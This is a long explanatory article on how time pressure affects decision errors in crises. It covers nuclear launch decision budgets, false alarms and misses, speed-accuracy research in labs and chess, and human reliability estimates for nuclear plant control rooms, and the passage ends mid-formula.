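# Decision speed and mistakes in crises: false alarms, trading halts, time pressure and AI decision support

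## What decision time is and how it bears on error

Decision time is the time a person has to judge a problem between learning of it and having to choose what to do. In a crisis, an officer at a radar screen may have only a few minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, and a president who hears of incoming missiles may have about as long. Reactor operators and stock traders work against deadlines too. Any of them can act on a threat that does not exist or fail to act on one that does. Psychologists, political scientists and military planners have argued for decades about whether less time makes these mistakes more likely. Software that gathers and ranks information faster than any staff could has revived the debate, since some of its supporters expect it to leave people more time to think.

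A good deal of evidence supports the common view that haste causes mistakes, but whether it does in a given case depends on what makes the decision fast, how people use the time they have, and which mistake they fear more.

### What makes a situation a crisis

Much of the later research starts from the political scientist Charles Hermann's definition of a crisis. *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969) defines a crisis as a situation that threatens goals the decision-makers rank highly, takes them by surprise, and leaves them little time to respond before events turn the decision into a different one. The deadline therefore depends on when the situation changes, not on a calendar date. In June 1950 American officials came to believe that North Korea would soon hold the whole Korean peninsula unless the United States stepped in. President Truman first met advisers on a Sunday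 evening and committed ground troops early the following Friday. If he had waited until the peninsula fell, he would have had to decide whether to retake it.

Hermann judged decision time by how the decision-makers perceived it, and noted that the officials of 1950 seem to have felt even more rushed than the calendar suggests. Hermann added that a detected missile launch would leave even less time.

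*Crises in World Politics* (1982), which tests hypotheses on 185 cases from 1945 to 1962, reports that Hermann had by then stopped treating surprise as a necessary condition for a crisis. The research project behind that article kept threat and time pressure but replaced surprise with the likelihood of military hostilities.

Time pressure is less common in crises than the definition implies. Margaret Hermann and Bruce Dayton (2009), in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, examined 77 crises that the people in charge saw as highly threatening, among them the Madrid bombing, the Bhopal chemical spill and the Thai currency collapse of 1997. In 55 of them, policymakers believed they had time to act. Only 15 fitted the full definition, which combines threat, surprise and short time. Graduate students wrote the underlying case studies and pairs of coders turned them into data,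 so the exact figures deserve some caution. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that findings about split-second choices apply to a minority of the events people call crises.

### A nearer deadline and faster preparation

"Shortening decision time" can mean that the deadline moves closer. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, puts a missile's flight time at 30 minutes from the other side of the planet and 15 minutes from a submarine near the coast. A president facing the submarine's missile has half as long for detection, advice, judgement and orders combined.

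The phrase can also mean that preparation gets faster while the deadline stays the same. If a warning centre needs four minutes to confirm a launch instead of eight, the process looks faster, but the person deciding has four more minutes to think. The two changes have opposite effects on judgement, and arguments about speed go wrong when they treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

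The US Congress ordered a study of ways to give the president more time to decide on using nuclear weapons, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, carried it out. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), Chambers, Warden and colleagues treat adding minutes and making better use of the existing minutes as separate remedies. They also note that time pressure is only one cause of bad nuclear decisions. Wrong assumptions, information overload and groupthink (a close group's habit of suppressing doubts to keep agreement) can lead to bad decisions even when there is plenty of time.

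### The time budget

A time budget is the total time before the deadline, divided among the jobs that have to happen within it. Suppose a missile will land 30 minutes after launch, and a president wants the option of firing American missiles before it does. Strategists call that option launch on warning. The budget might look like this:

| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Detect the launch and assess whether it is real | 8 |
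| Connect the president with advisers and brief them | 6 |
| Send the order and launch | 10 |
| Left for judgement | 6 |

These are illustrative round numbers, there to show the arithmetic. Judgement gets whatever remains: 30 − 8 − 6 − 10 = 6.

Judgement gets only the time left over from the other stages, so it changes proportionally far more than the total does. A flight five minutes shorter reduces the total time by a sixth, but cuts the time for judgement from six minutes to one. Halving the time for detection and assessment raises the time for judgement from six minutes to ten. With a 15-minute flight, the other three stages alone overrun the deadline by nine minutes, so the president cannot decide in time unless those stages get shorter.

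Published estimates of how long a president would actually have to decide on a nuclear launch vary widely, though none of those cited here exceeds twelve minutes. Blair writes that in some high-threat situations the military may compress the president's briefing to as little as 30 seconds and then press for a decision in six minutes or less. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, repeat an estimate of at most twelve minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best, after deducting the time needed to confirm the attack and launch the missiles. Execution time also varies, and Brown and Lewis put the launch process at two minutes for silo-based missiles and twelve for submarines.

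The subtraction can understate the time available for thinking. Chambers and colleagues describe officials going back and forth between assessing the situation and working out responses, so some thinking can start before the assessment ends. The subtraction can also overstate how useful the six minutes are, because the president may not have a full set of advisers. Blair reports that in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries, word often failed to reach key advisers in time. On some occasions none of them joined the call, and the president could talk only to the head of Strategic Command, the military command in charge of nuclear forces.

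AI gives leaders more decision time if the minutes that software saves reach the person who decides, but not if a nearer deadline or a longer list of options to brief uses them up.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is acting on a threat that does not exist, and a miss is failing to act on one that does. Any warning system that works from imperfect evidence will produce both. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) explain why in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, using the example of high eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In their illustration, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Wherever the doctor sets the cut-off in that range, some healthy people will fall above it and some sick people below it.

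Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In Swets and colleagues' figures for breast cancer screening, a radiologist who acts whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 5 per cent might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. With the same evidence, lowering the cut-off to 2 per cent would catch 95 cancers but flag 50 healthy women. Only evidence that better separates the sick from the healthy can reduce both errors at once.

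Where the cut-off should sit depends on how common the condition is and how much harm each error would do. A ship's captain may lose the crew by missing an attacking aircraft, or kill everyone aboard an airliner by mistaking it for one. A president who mistakenly launches in response to a missile warning could start a nuclear war. Chambers and colleagues count as miscalculation both launching on a false warning or a misread situation and failing to order a strike in time when one would have helped.

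Time pressure can cause two kinds of error. A crew in a hurry may fire just in case, which amounts to lowering the cut-off and produces false alarms. It may also freeze, which produces misses. A change in procedure that reduces one kind of error can easily increase the other, and a combined error count will not show this.

### Why faster answers tend to be worse

When the task and the person stay the same, quicker answers are usually less accurate. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces its first demonstration in choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and sorted the answers by how long each had taken. Researchers have since found the effect in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants.

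The usual explanation of decision time is that a decision-maker gathers evidence bit by bit and stops when it reaches a required amount. *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus* describes an experiment that closely matches this idea. Lights flashed to the left or right of a rat, and each flash had a 75 per cent chance of being on the side with the reward. The rat could respond at any time. Across 32 rats and more than 514,000 trials, most rats chose correctly more often when they waited longer.

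An observer could count the flashes and always answer as soon as one side is ahead by a fixed number. The probabilities follow from the 75 per cent figure.

| Lead required before answering | Average number of flashes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 3 | 5.6 | 96% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 99% |

An early flash on the wrong side misleads an observer who decides quickly, but later flashes can outweigh it if the observer waits. Each increase in the required lead improves accuracy by less. Requiring a lead of two flashes instead of one takes about two more flashes and raises accuracy by 15 percentage points. Going from two to three takes slightly more flashes than that and adds six points.

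Researchers call the running lead the decision variable, the required lead the boundary, and the average rate at which the evidence builds up the drift. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of such models in traffic research, sets out these terms. Lowering the boundary gives faster answers and more mistakes. Raising the drift can make answers both faster and more accurate. If the chance of each flash being on the correct side rose to 90 per cent, an observer who waited for a lead of two would need only 2.4 flashes on average and would be right 99 per cent of the time. A tool that gives people clearer evidence can raise the drift in this way, while a nearer deadline works like a lower boundary. An organisation could introduce both at once and not know which had the larger effect.

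A rival explanation is that people under a deadline guess on some trials and answer carefully on the rest, rather than weighing less evidence. Heitz describes how Swensson tested this by asking people to judge which of two rectangles was longer. Guessing explained the results when the difference was easy to see, but when it was hard to see, accuracy still varied with time after Swensson set aside the likely guesses. For difficult judgements, haste therefore seems to reduce accuracy gradually as well as making people more likely to guess.

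Waiting for near-certainty is rarely the best policy in these models. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) uses a standard measure, the reward rate, which divides the chance of a correct answer by the time each round takes:

reward rate = c / (DT + T_D)

Here c is the probability of being right, DT the average time to decide, and T_D the pause before the next round. If the pause lasts as long as 20 flashes, the observer in the table does best with a lead of two, because a lead of one results in too many mistakes and a lead of three takes too long. This measure suits somebody who makes the same small choice hundreds of times. A president who may face one nuclear alarm in a term has no next round, so the harm from waiting has to come from the options that disappear in the meantime.

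### What extra time can buy

Extra minutes help when they bring in evidence that was not in the first report. A worked example, again with invented figures, shows how much they help.

Say the probability that a missile attack is under way, before any alarm, is 1 in 100,000. A sensor then gives an alarm, and such an alarm is 1,000 times likelier during an attack than at other times. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the prior odds by that ratio:

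1/100,000 × 1,000 = 1/100

The alarm has raised the chance of a real attack a thousandfold, to about 1 per cent. The alarm is still about 99 per cent likely to be false because attacks are so rare.

Suppose the president's staff wait for a second, independent sensor, one that would detect a real attack 95 times out of 100, and it registers nothing. Silence would happen in only 5 per cent of real attacks but in nearly every false alarm, so the odds shrink by a factor of 20:

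1/100 × 0.05 = 1/2,000

That is a probability of about 0.05 per cent. If the second sensor had also given an alarm, and it gives false ones only one time in a thousand, the probability would have risen to about 90 per cent. Either way, the president would have learned far more by waiting a few minutes for the second sensor than by spending them studying the first alarm.

A second alarm raises the probability of an attack only if it is independent of the first. If one faulty computer chip feeds both displays, the second alarm repeats the first and the probability should stay at 1 per cent. Swets and colleagues make the general point that counting the same information twice artificially doubles its weight. To guard against this, American procedure requires confirmation from two sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, before officers assess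 a missile attack as a viable threat. Confirmation can take time, because satellites detect the heat of a launch early but ground radar cannot detect the missile until it climbs into view. A blank radar screen in the first minutes is therefore not evidence that the alarm is false.

The starting probability of an attack matters just as much. In a severe international crisis it might be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000. The same single alarm would then put the chance of a real attack at about 91 per cent, and a silent second sensor would lower it only to about one in three. The warning officers would have done the same work in the same number of minutes, but the president would still face a terrible choice. Extra time is worth most when the situation outside the warning centre is calm, so a few more minutes may not help a leader much at the height of a confrontation.

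### When waiting makes things worse

Standage, Wang and colleagues (2015) observe in *Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off* that hasty decisions are often poor and that accurate ones are useless if they come too late. Hermann gives the Hungarian uprising of 1956 as an example of a late decision. American policymakers were preoccupied with the attack on Egypt by Britain, France and Israel, and they reached no decision on Hungary until Soviet troops had radically changed the situation there and the options had disappeared. The delay came more from distraction than from deliberation, and Hermann doubts that the policymakers saw much of a threat to American goals.

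Chambers and colleagues argue that waiting can be dangerous in a nuclear war. An enemy who has already used nuclear weapons may be preparing to use more, and a president who holds back because they lack confidence in the intelligence may lose the chance to prevent the next strike. They recommend that the United States keep its ability to act within minutes. Blair, who examines much the same procedures, calls a six-minute deadline ridiculous and wants the country to give up launch on warning.

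They disagree largely about how real the deadline is. Chambers and colleagues themselves say that American submarines on patrol are highly survivable, and that pressure to fire the silo-based missiles within minutes would be high only in a massive attack, which they consider extremely unlikely. If enough of the force would survive to retaliate later, the deadline applies only to the silo-based missiles, and the president can let it pass. The deadline therefore seems to me the weakest part of the case for speed, at least where false warnings are concerned. The submarines' survivability weakens their argument less when an enemy has already begun to use nuclear weapons, since a surviving submarine does not by itself stop the next strike.

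Long deliberation carries its own risk. Hermann hypothesised that when officials see a threat coming and have plenty of time, groups inside and outside government commit to their favoured solutions and then bargain over them. Margaret Hermann and Dayton found something similar in their cases. Groupthink appeared in 53 per cent of the crises that policymakers had anticipated and had time to deal with, about as often as in those that were both sudden and urgent (50 per cent). It was rarer, at 33 per cent, in crises that came as a surprise but left time to think, and in that group policymakers also developed a range of options most often, in 83 per cent of cases. These figures are weak evidence, because that group contains only 16 crises and there is no way to tell what caused what. They do fit the Bayesian example, since people who settled on a view long ago are likely to read each new report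 as confirmation and so count the same evidence repeatedly.

For any crisis decision, then, it makes sense to ask how long people had, what they used the time for, and which error followed. The length of time alone explains little, because ten minutes might produce a radar reading or be spent trying to reach the defence secretary by phone.

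## Experiments on people under time pressure

Psychologists usually study time pressure by giving people a task and cutting the time they have for it. *A Meta-Analysis Of The Effect Of Time Pressure On Human Performance* (Szalma, Hancock and Quinn, 2008) pooled 827 effect sizes from 125 reports of such work. An effect size here is the gap between hurried and unhurried performance, put on a common scale so that different experiments can be compared. On average, time pressure made performance slightly worse. That average combines measures of speed, which often improved, and accuracy, which often fell, so it probably understates how many more mistakes people made.

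Under time pressure, people were faster but less accurate on perceptual tasks, such as spotting a signal, and cognitive tasks, such as working out an answer. The few studies of motor tasks, which involve skilled movement, suggested that pressure slowed people down, but the evidence on accuracy was inconclusive. Results varied widely between studies, and Szalma and colleagues concluded that the type of task was probably not the only reason.

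### When haste does no harm

In some experiments, time pressure even improves performance. *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004) reports two experiments in which people saw one of two cues, predicted an outcome, and learned the odds by experience. (A base rate is how common an outcome is overall, whatever the cue.) With two cues in each experiment, there were four comparisons. In one, people under time pressure predicted the likelier outcome more often, which improved their performance. In two others, they changed their predictions but did no better or worse. In the fourth, they did worse.

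Haste can improve people's predictions if it makes them vary their answers less. Suppose one of two outcomes follows a cue 70 per cent of the time. Someone who always predicts that outcome will be right 70 per cent of the time. Many people instead vary their predictions roughly in line with the odds, and someone who predicts the likelier outcome on 70 per cent of trials will be right on only 58 per cent of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the two outcomes are equally likely, any mix of predictions will be right half the time, so haste can change the answers without changing the score. The researchers thought people were using a shortcut, matching outcomes to cues without regard to how reliable the cues were. Whether such a shortcut lowers the score depends on the odds.

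How experimenters handle late answers can also distort results. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* describes a dispute over whether time pressure changes how much people cooperate. The original studies excluded about half of their participants for missing the time limit, and some critics think this explains why other researchers could not reproduce the finding. Such exclusions would matter even more in research on crises, because a person who cannot decide before the deadline may have made the mistake being studied, a miss.

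### Why a simple rule can beat a longer calculation

The most thorough way to choose among several options is to score each one on everything that matters, weight the scores by importance and add them up. This can be a bad method when time is short. In an invented example, an ambulance dispatcher has to choose among four hospitals. The scores run from 0 to 10, where higher is better, and the weights are in brackets.

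| Hospital | Travel time (0.6) | Free beds (0.2) | Surgeons on duty (0.1) | Blood supply (0.1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4.7 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 5.6 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7.4 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 6.7 |

A dispatcher who has time to read all sixteen scores picks C. One who goes through the hospitals in order and has time for only eight scores can total only A and B, and picks B. B is worse than a random choice, which would score 6.1 on average. A dispatcher who looks only at travel time reads four scores and picks C.

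The shortcut works here because travel time has most of the weight. If all four scores counted equally, D would be best at 7.0, but the dispatcher who looked only at travel time would still pick C, which would tie for last at 6.0.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, ran a contest of this kind on a computer. They programmed ten rules for choosing and applied each to 200 random problems in every one of 288 set-ups. As a stand-in for time, they counted the elementary steps a rule needed, such as reading a value or comparing two, and in some set-ups they stopped the rule after 50, 100 or 150 steps. They scored each choice like this:

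relative accuracy = (value of chosen option − value of random choice) / (value of best option − value of random choice)

A score of 1 means the best possible choice and 0 means no better than chance. Full weighting took 160 steps on average and, with no time limit, always scored 1. When one attribute mattered far more than the others, picking the option that was best on that attribute scored 0.90 in about 40 per cent as many steps.

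With a limit of 50 steps, the score for full weighting dropped to 0.2 in one type of problem. Elimination by aspects discards every option that falls short on the most important attribute, then does the same with the next attribute, until one option remains. Its score fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, and it was the most accurate rule in three of the four types of problem. Payne and colleagues concluded that under severe time pressure it is better to make a "quick, if dirty" check of every option than to study some of them carefully. They assumed that every step takes equally long, which they admit is too simple. Their conclusion still seems useful for a warning centre, where a team could easily spend all its time on one explanation of a radar track and never look at the others.

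### How people adapt to a deadline

Payne and colleagues then tested whether people switch to the methods that worked best in the simulation. They asked 16 undergraduates at Duke University to choose one gamble from each set of four, with a chance of winning up to $9.99. The odds and payoffs were hidden behind boxes on a screen, and a student had to move the cursor onto a box to read it. This let the computer record what each student looked at, in what order and for how long. Each student faced 40 problems, half with no time limit and half with a limit of 15 seconds. Ten other students did the same experiment with a limit of 25 seconds.

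| | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened per problem | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

Students with 15 seconds worked faster, left out much of the information and focused more on the most important part of the rest. They also shifted somewhat from studying one gamble at a time to comparing all the gambles on one outcome. Students with 25 seconds mostly just worked faster. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then drop information, and change their method only if that is not enough. The evidence for this order is weak because it comes from comparing two small experiments, and the change of method at 15 seconds was slight.

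Accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.48 under the 15-second limit, but nearly all of the loss came in the first 20 problems. By the last 20, hurried students did about as well as unhurried ones. A 25-second limit lowered accuracy only in the first half. Practice seems to have taught the students which shortcuts worked, and few leaders in a crisis have had that kind of practice.

People also adapt less well when a situation calls for conflicting responses. *When time is money* describes experiments in which delay reduced the payoff. People told to aim for accuracy had lower expected payoffs than people told to save effort. Telling decision-makers to be careful can therefore backfire if the options get worse while they think.

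### Experts who recognise the situation

The students had to work out an answer from unfamiliar figures. The psychologist Gary Klein, whose reports for the US Army include *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (1997), argued that experienced people in emergencies rarely choose that way. His best-known account came from interviews with fire commanders. A commander arrives at a burning building and recognises it as a familiar kind of fire. That recognition brings a sense of what will happen next, signs to watch for and a usual response. The commander imagines carrying out the response and, if it seems to work, gives the order. If it does not, the commander changes the plan or tries the next one that comes to mind, without ever comparing several options side by side.

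If Klein is right, a short deadline should do experts little harm, because recognition takes seconds. It should hurt novices more, since they have to reason their way to an answer.

Chess is well suited to studying time pressure because players compete under very different time limits and other people can judge every move. *Expert Performance and Time Pressure* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2016) describes a 1988 study that Klein ran with Calderwood and Crandall. Three masters and three weaker players played both regulation games and blitz games, in which each player had five minutes for the whole game. A grandmaster then graded the moves on a five-point scale without knowing the player's strength or the type of game. The masters' moves got higher grades, but grades did not differ between blitz and regulation games.

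That result fits Klein's account, but six players are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Chabris and Hearst later used a computer to check hundreds of games by 23 grandmasters. They found more and larger blunders in games with roughly 25 to 30 minutes per player than in games at the standard pace.

Vidulich and Tsang studied 13 grandmasters, including Garry Kasparov, then world champion, who played both a standard and a blitz tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands in 1999. They used a chess program to measure how much worse each move was than the best one available. The average loss per move rose from 0.180 in standard games to 0.406 in blitz, in units of roughly one pawn, and all 13 players did worse in blitz. Higher-rated players did better than lower-rated ones in blitz, as one would expect if skill protects against the effects of haste, although Vidulich and Tsang cite an earlier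 study that suggests the opposite.

Experts can still rely heavily on recognition when time is short. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, examined a leading chess grandmaster who played about half a dozen other grandmasters at once, which left far less time for each move. The player's results were only slightly weaker than in normal tournaments. A top player can evidently choose good moves at a glance, but makes more mistakes than with time to check.

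How well recognition works also depends on the problem. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), researchers showed chess players long-term strategic positions and short-term tactical ones, and asked them to choose quickly, then again after more thought. The weaker players had more trouble with the tactical positions, especially under time pressure. Tactics often depend on one exact sequence of moves, so a general sense of what a good position looks like may not help much.

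### Why fast moves look better

The largest chess study appears to contradict the findings above. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 games between professionals, who each had at least two hours to think. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which players often know by heart, and counted a move as the best if it matched the choice of a strong chess program. Comparing moves by the same player in the same game, they found that each extra minute of thought was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing the best move.

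A plain comparison of fast and slow moves is misleading, though, because players think longest about the hardest positions. Here is an invented example in which thinking longer always helps:

| | Quick moves | Correct | Slow moves | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy positions | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Hard positions | 10 | 3 (30%) | 90 | 36 (40%) |
| All positions | 100 | 75 (75%) | 100 | 45 (45%) |

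Slow moves are ten points better than fast ones in both easy and hard positions. They look thirty points worse when all positions are combined because most of them are made in hard positions.

Sunde and colleagues adjusted for this problem by measuring how much searching the program had to do in each position and how far the best move stood ahead of the next best. They also accounted for the time left on the player's clock. The link between speed and quality shrank to 1.6 points per minute. Before the adjustment, players with more time left seemed to play slightly worse. With the difficulty of the position and the time spent on the move held constant, the chance of finding the best move was 0.6 points higher for every ten more minutes on the clock.

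The published version of the study, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (2026), adds faster games to the data. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports about 62,000 moves from rapid games and 74,000 from blitz. The paper again links faster moves to better ones, and also links greater time pressure to worse ones.

These two results are compatible because deciding quickly is different from having little time on the clock. Sunde and colleagues explain the first result with psychologists' models of evidence gathering. When a position gives a player strong evidence early, the player decides soon and is usually right. When the evidence is weak, the player thinks for a long time and may still be wrong. The program's measures of difficulty cannot fully capture this, because a position that is simple for a computer may baffle a particular human. In the experiment with rats and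 flashing lights, every trial offered evidence of the same quality, so the benefit of waiting was clear.

*Complex decisions* (2026), a press release from Sunde's university, LMU, quotes him as saying that at a constant objective difficulty "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions". This accurately describes the data, but it doesn't imply that a player who is stuck would do better by moving sooner. Comparisons of fast and slow decisions in past crises can be misread in the same way, and no program can measure how hard each of those decisions was.

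### Time pressure and risk-taking

Haste might also change how much risk people accept. Consumer Researcher's *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* summarises a meta-analysis by Belli, Carrillat, Zlatevska and Cowley of 213 effect sizes from 83 papers published between 1981 and 2021. Roughly three effects showed more risk-taking under time pressure for every two that showed less.

Part of the disagreement comes from how experimenters create the pressure. The shift towards risk was greater in experiments that compared a deadline with no deadline than in those that compared a tight deadline with a looser one. People who had learned the odds by trial and error also shifted further towards risk than people who had read a description of them. A president hears the odds of an attack in a briefing and has no experience of real attacks, so a president under time pressure might lean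 towards caution, though findings about consumer choices may not apply to nuclear ones.

The effect of time pressure also depends on whether people stand to gain or lose. The *Tempus Fugit* experiments found that it had no effect on people's attitude to risk when they could only gain, but made them more cautious when they could only lose. When they could do either, time pressure made them more averse to losses and keener on gains, depending on how the experimenters presented the gamble.

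Some apparent changes in risk-taking may be errors. If a person normally picks the safer of two gambles 90 times out of 100, and time pressure turns 20 of the 100 choices into coin flips, they will pick the riskier gamble about 18 times instead of 10, even though their willingness to take risks hasn't changed.

For a ship's captain facing an unidentified aircraft, neither firing nor holding fire is clearly the cautious choice. Even if experiments reliably showed that haste makes people more cautious, we could not predict from this whether the captain's error would be a false alarm or a miss.

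### From short tasks to real crises

Much of this evidence comes from students and games because, as Vidulich and Tsang point out, experts are hard to recruit for laboratory work and realistic simulators are expensive. They still apply their chess results to pilots who suddenly have to take over from a failing autopilot, since chess and flying both depend on trained pattern recognition and sometimes leave very little time to think.

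Vidulich and Tsang's main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. French investigators concluded that the crew should have been able to handle the fault but probably never understood that they had only lost their speed readings. One pilot's control inputs stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea about four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard. In Klein's account, this would be a failure of recognition. If the crew had identified the fault, they could have followed a known procedure, and four minutes would probably have been enough. Vidulich and Tsang conclude that designers should keep pilots involved while the automation is working, so that they do not have to understand the whole situation from scratch when it fails.

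The gambling experiments probably understate how much extra time helps in a crisis. Every figure was on the screen from the start, so students with more time could only read and think more, whereas extra minutes in a missile alert may bring a second sensor's report. Each student also decided alone, with no advisers to consult.

Other differences could make haste look more harmful in the laboratory than it would be on the job. The students were new to the task, and the harm mostly faded with practice, so a well-drilled crew facing a fault it has rehearsed may lose little by acting quickly. Higher stakes could help or hurt, since fear can sharpen attention or scatter it, and the effect can't be judged from an experiment with a $9.99 prize. The grandmasters at Wijk aan Zee had far more practice and far more at stake than the students, yet haste still more than doubled their average loss per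 move.

The experiments give good reason to expect more errors when someone else shortens the time for a difficult judgement, but we cannot use them to estimate how many more to expect at five minutes or at thirty. Engineers who write safety rules for nuclear reactors have had to make such estimates.

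## Nuclear plant control rooms and the thirty-minute rule

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so a crew facing a fault has limited time to make sure cooling water keeps reaching the core. Severe accidents are too rare for regulators to count how often crews fail to do this in time, so they estimate it using human reliability analysis. This field has produced the most explicit estimates of how the probability of error depends on the time available.

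### The time-reliability curve

The best-known numbers come from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and finished in 1983. Their method, THERP, splits a job into steps, gives each step a probability of error and adds up the ways the whole job can fail. For diagnosis it uses a time-reliability curve, which gives the chance that a control room crew has still not correctly identified an abnormal event after a given number of minutes. Analysts usually quote these points from the standard curve:

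| Minutes available for diagnosis | Chance of no correct diagnosis | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certain | – |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 to near certain |
| 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 60 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 300 |

Between ten and thirty minutes, every extra ten minutes cuts the chance of failure by a factor of ten. After thirty minutes, the next tenfold reduction takes another half hour.

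Suppose a crew has to open a backup valve within 30 minutes of an alarm, and opening it takes 10. That leaves 20 minutes for diagnosis, with a 1 in 100 chance of failing to diagnose the problem in time. If the crew also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the wrong valve, the total chance of failure is about 0.011. A larger water tank that moves the deadline to 40 minutes leaves 30 for diagnosis, which lowers the chance of failed diagnosis to 1 in 1,000 and the total to 0.002. A third more time therefore cuts the chance of failure by a factor of more than five. Half of the remaining risk is from opening the wrong valve, which the curve does not cover.

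The ranges in the table are so wide that the best estimate for 20 minutes, 1 in 100, is at the edge of the range for 30 minutes. The curve is therefore much better evidence that extra time helps than of how much it helps.

### Where the numbers came from

Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC, list THERP's sources as data from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, and expert estimates. Records of workers skipping a step on an assembly line can be used to estimate how often slips happen, but they give little information about how long a crew needs to understand a fault it has never seen, so the diagnosis curve had to be based mostly on judgement. Kelly and Boring hold that THERP validates at least as well as any other technique. They also warn that experts are often poor at estimating probabilities, and that one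 confident expert can sway a whole panel.

The NRC later adopted a simpler method, SPAR-H, which takes its basic error rates from THERP. Diagnosis starts at 1 in 100 and carrying out an action at 1 in 1,000. The analyst then multiplies the rate by factors for stress, complexity, training, displays and other conditions, including the time available. For a diagnosis that normally takes 20 minutes, the time factors work like this:

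| Time available | Multiplier | Normal conditions | High stress, highly complex fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 13 minutes | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 minutes | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 31 to 40 minutes | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| More than 40 minutes | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

High stress doubles the rate and a highly complex fault multiplies it by five. With barely enough time as well, the factors multiply to M = 100, which would make failure certain. When three or more factors make things worse, SPAR-H therefore applies a correction that keeps the result below 1:

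probability = 0.01 × M / (0.01 × (M − 1) + 1) = 1 / 1.99 ≈ 0.5

In SPAR-H, spare time lowers the estimated chance of a diagnosis error only when the crew has more than 30 minutes. A crew with 20 minutes for a five-minute diagnosis is assigned the same 1 in 100 chance of error as a crew with exactly five minutes.

Boring and Blackman point out in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* that SPAR-H's source documents do not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. SPAR-H also borrows its basic error rates from THERP, so agreement between the two methods is only weak evidence that either is right.

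### What simulators have shown

*Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Liao, Bone and colleagues, 2012) compared such predictions with the performance of fourteen European crews in simulated accidents at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Two teams of analysts had predicted the crews' failure rates with ASEP, a shortened form of THERP that keeps a time-reliability curve for diagnosis.

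One team of analysts estimated that crews had a 0.025 (1 in 40) probability of failing the hardest task in a set of steam generator leaks. All seven crews that faced it failed. The analysts had not used the curve because they assumed that once a crew began following its emergency procedures, it had nothing left to diagnose. The crews actually had to keep reassessing the plant and changing their plans. Seven other crews faced a version of the task under different conditions and none failed, but the analysts barely distinguished between the two versions.

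In another scenario, a loss of feedwater, the analysts did use the curve. They predicted a failure probability of 0.312 for one task, and none of seven crews failed. This miss is much smaller than the first. If the true rate were 0.312, seven crews in a row would still succeed about 7 per cent of the time. Liao and colleagues attribute the miss mainly to a cautious assumption about how much time the crews had. These studies therefore test the analysts' choices more than the curve, and no simulator study with so few crews could confirm a figure like 1 in 10,000.

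The NRC has since acknowledged that many older methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of its own decisions. Its newer family of methods, IDHEAS, handles time differently. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021), in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, separate the chance that a crew runs out of time, Pt, from the chance that it gets the task wrong although it had enough time, Pc:

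probability of failure = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc)

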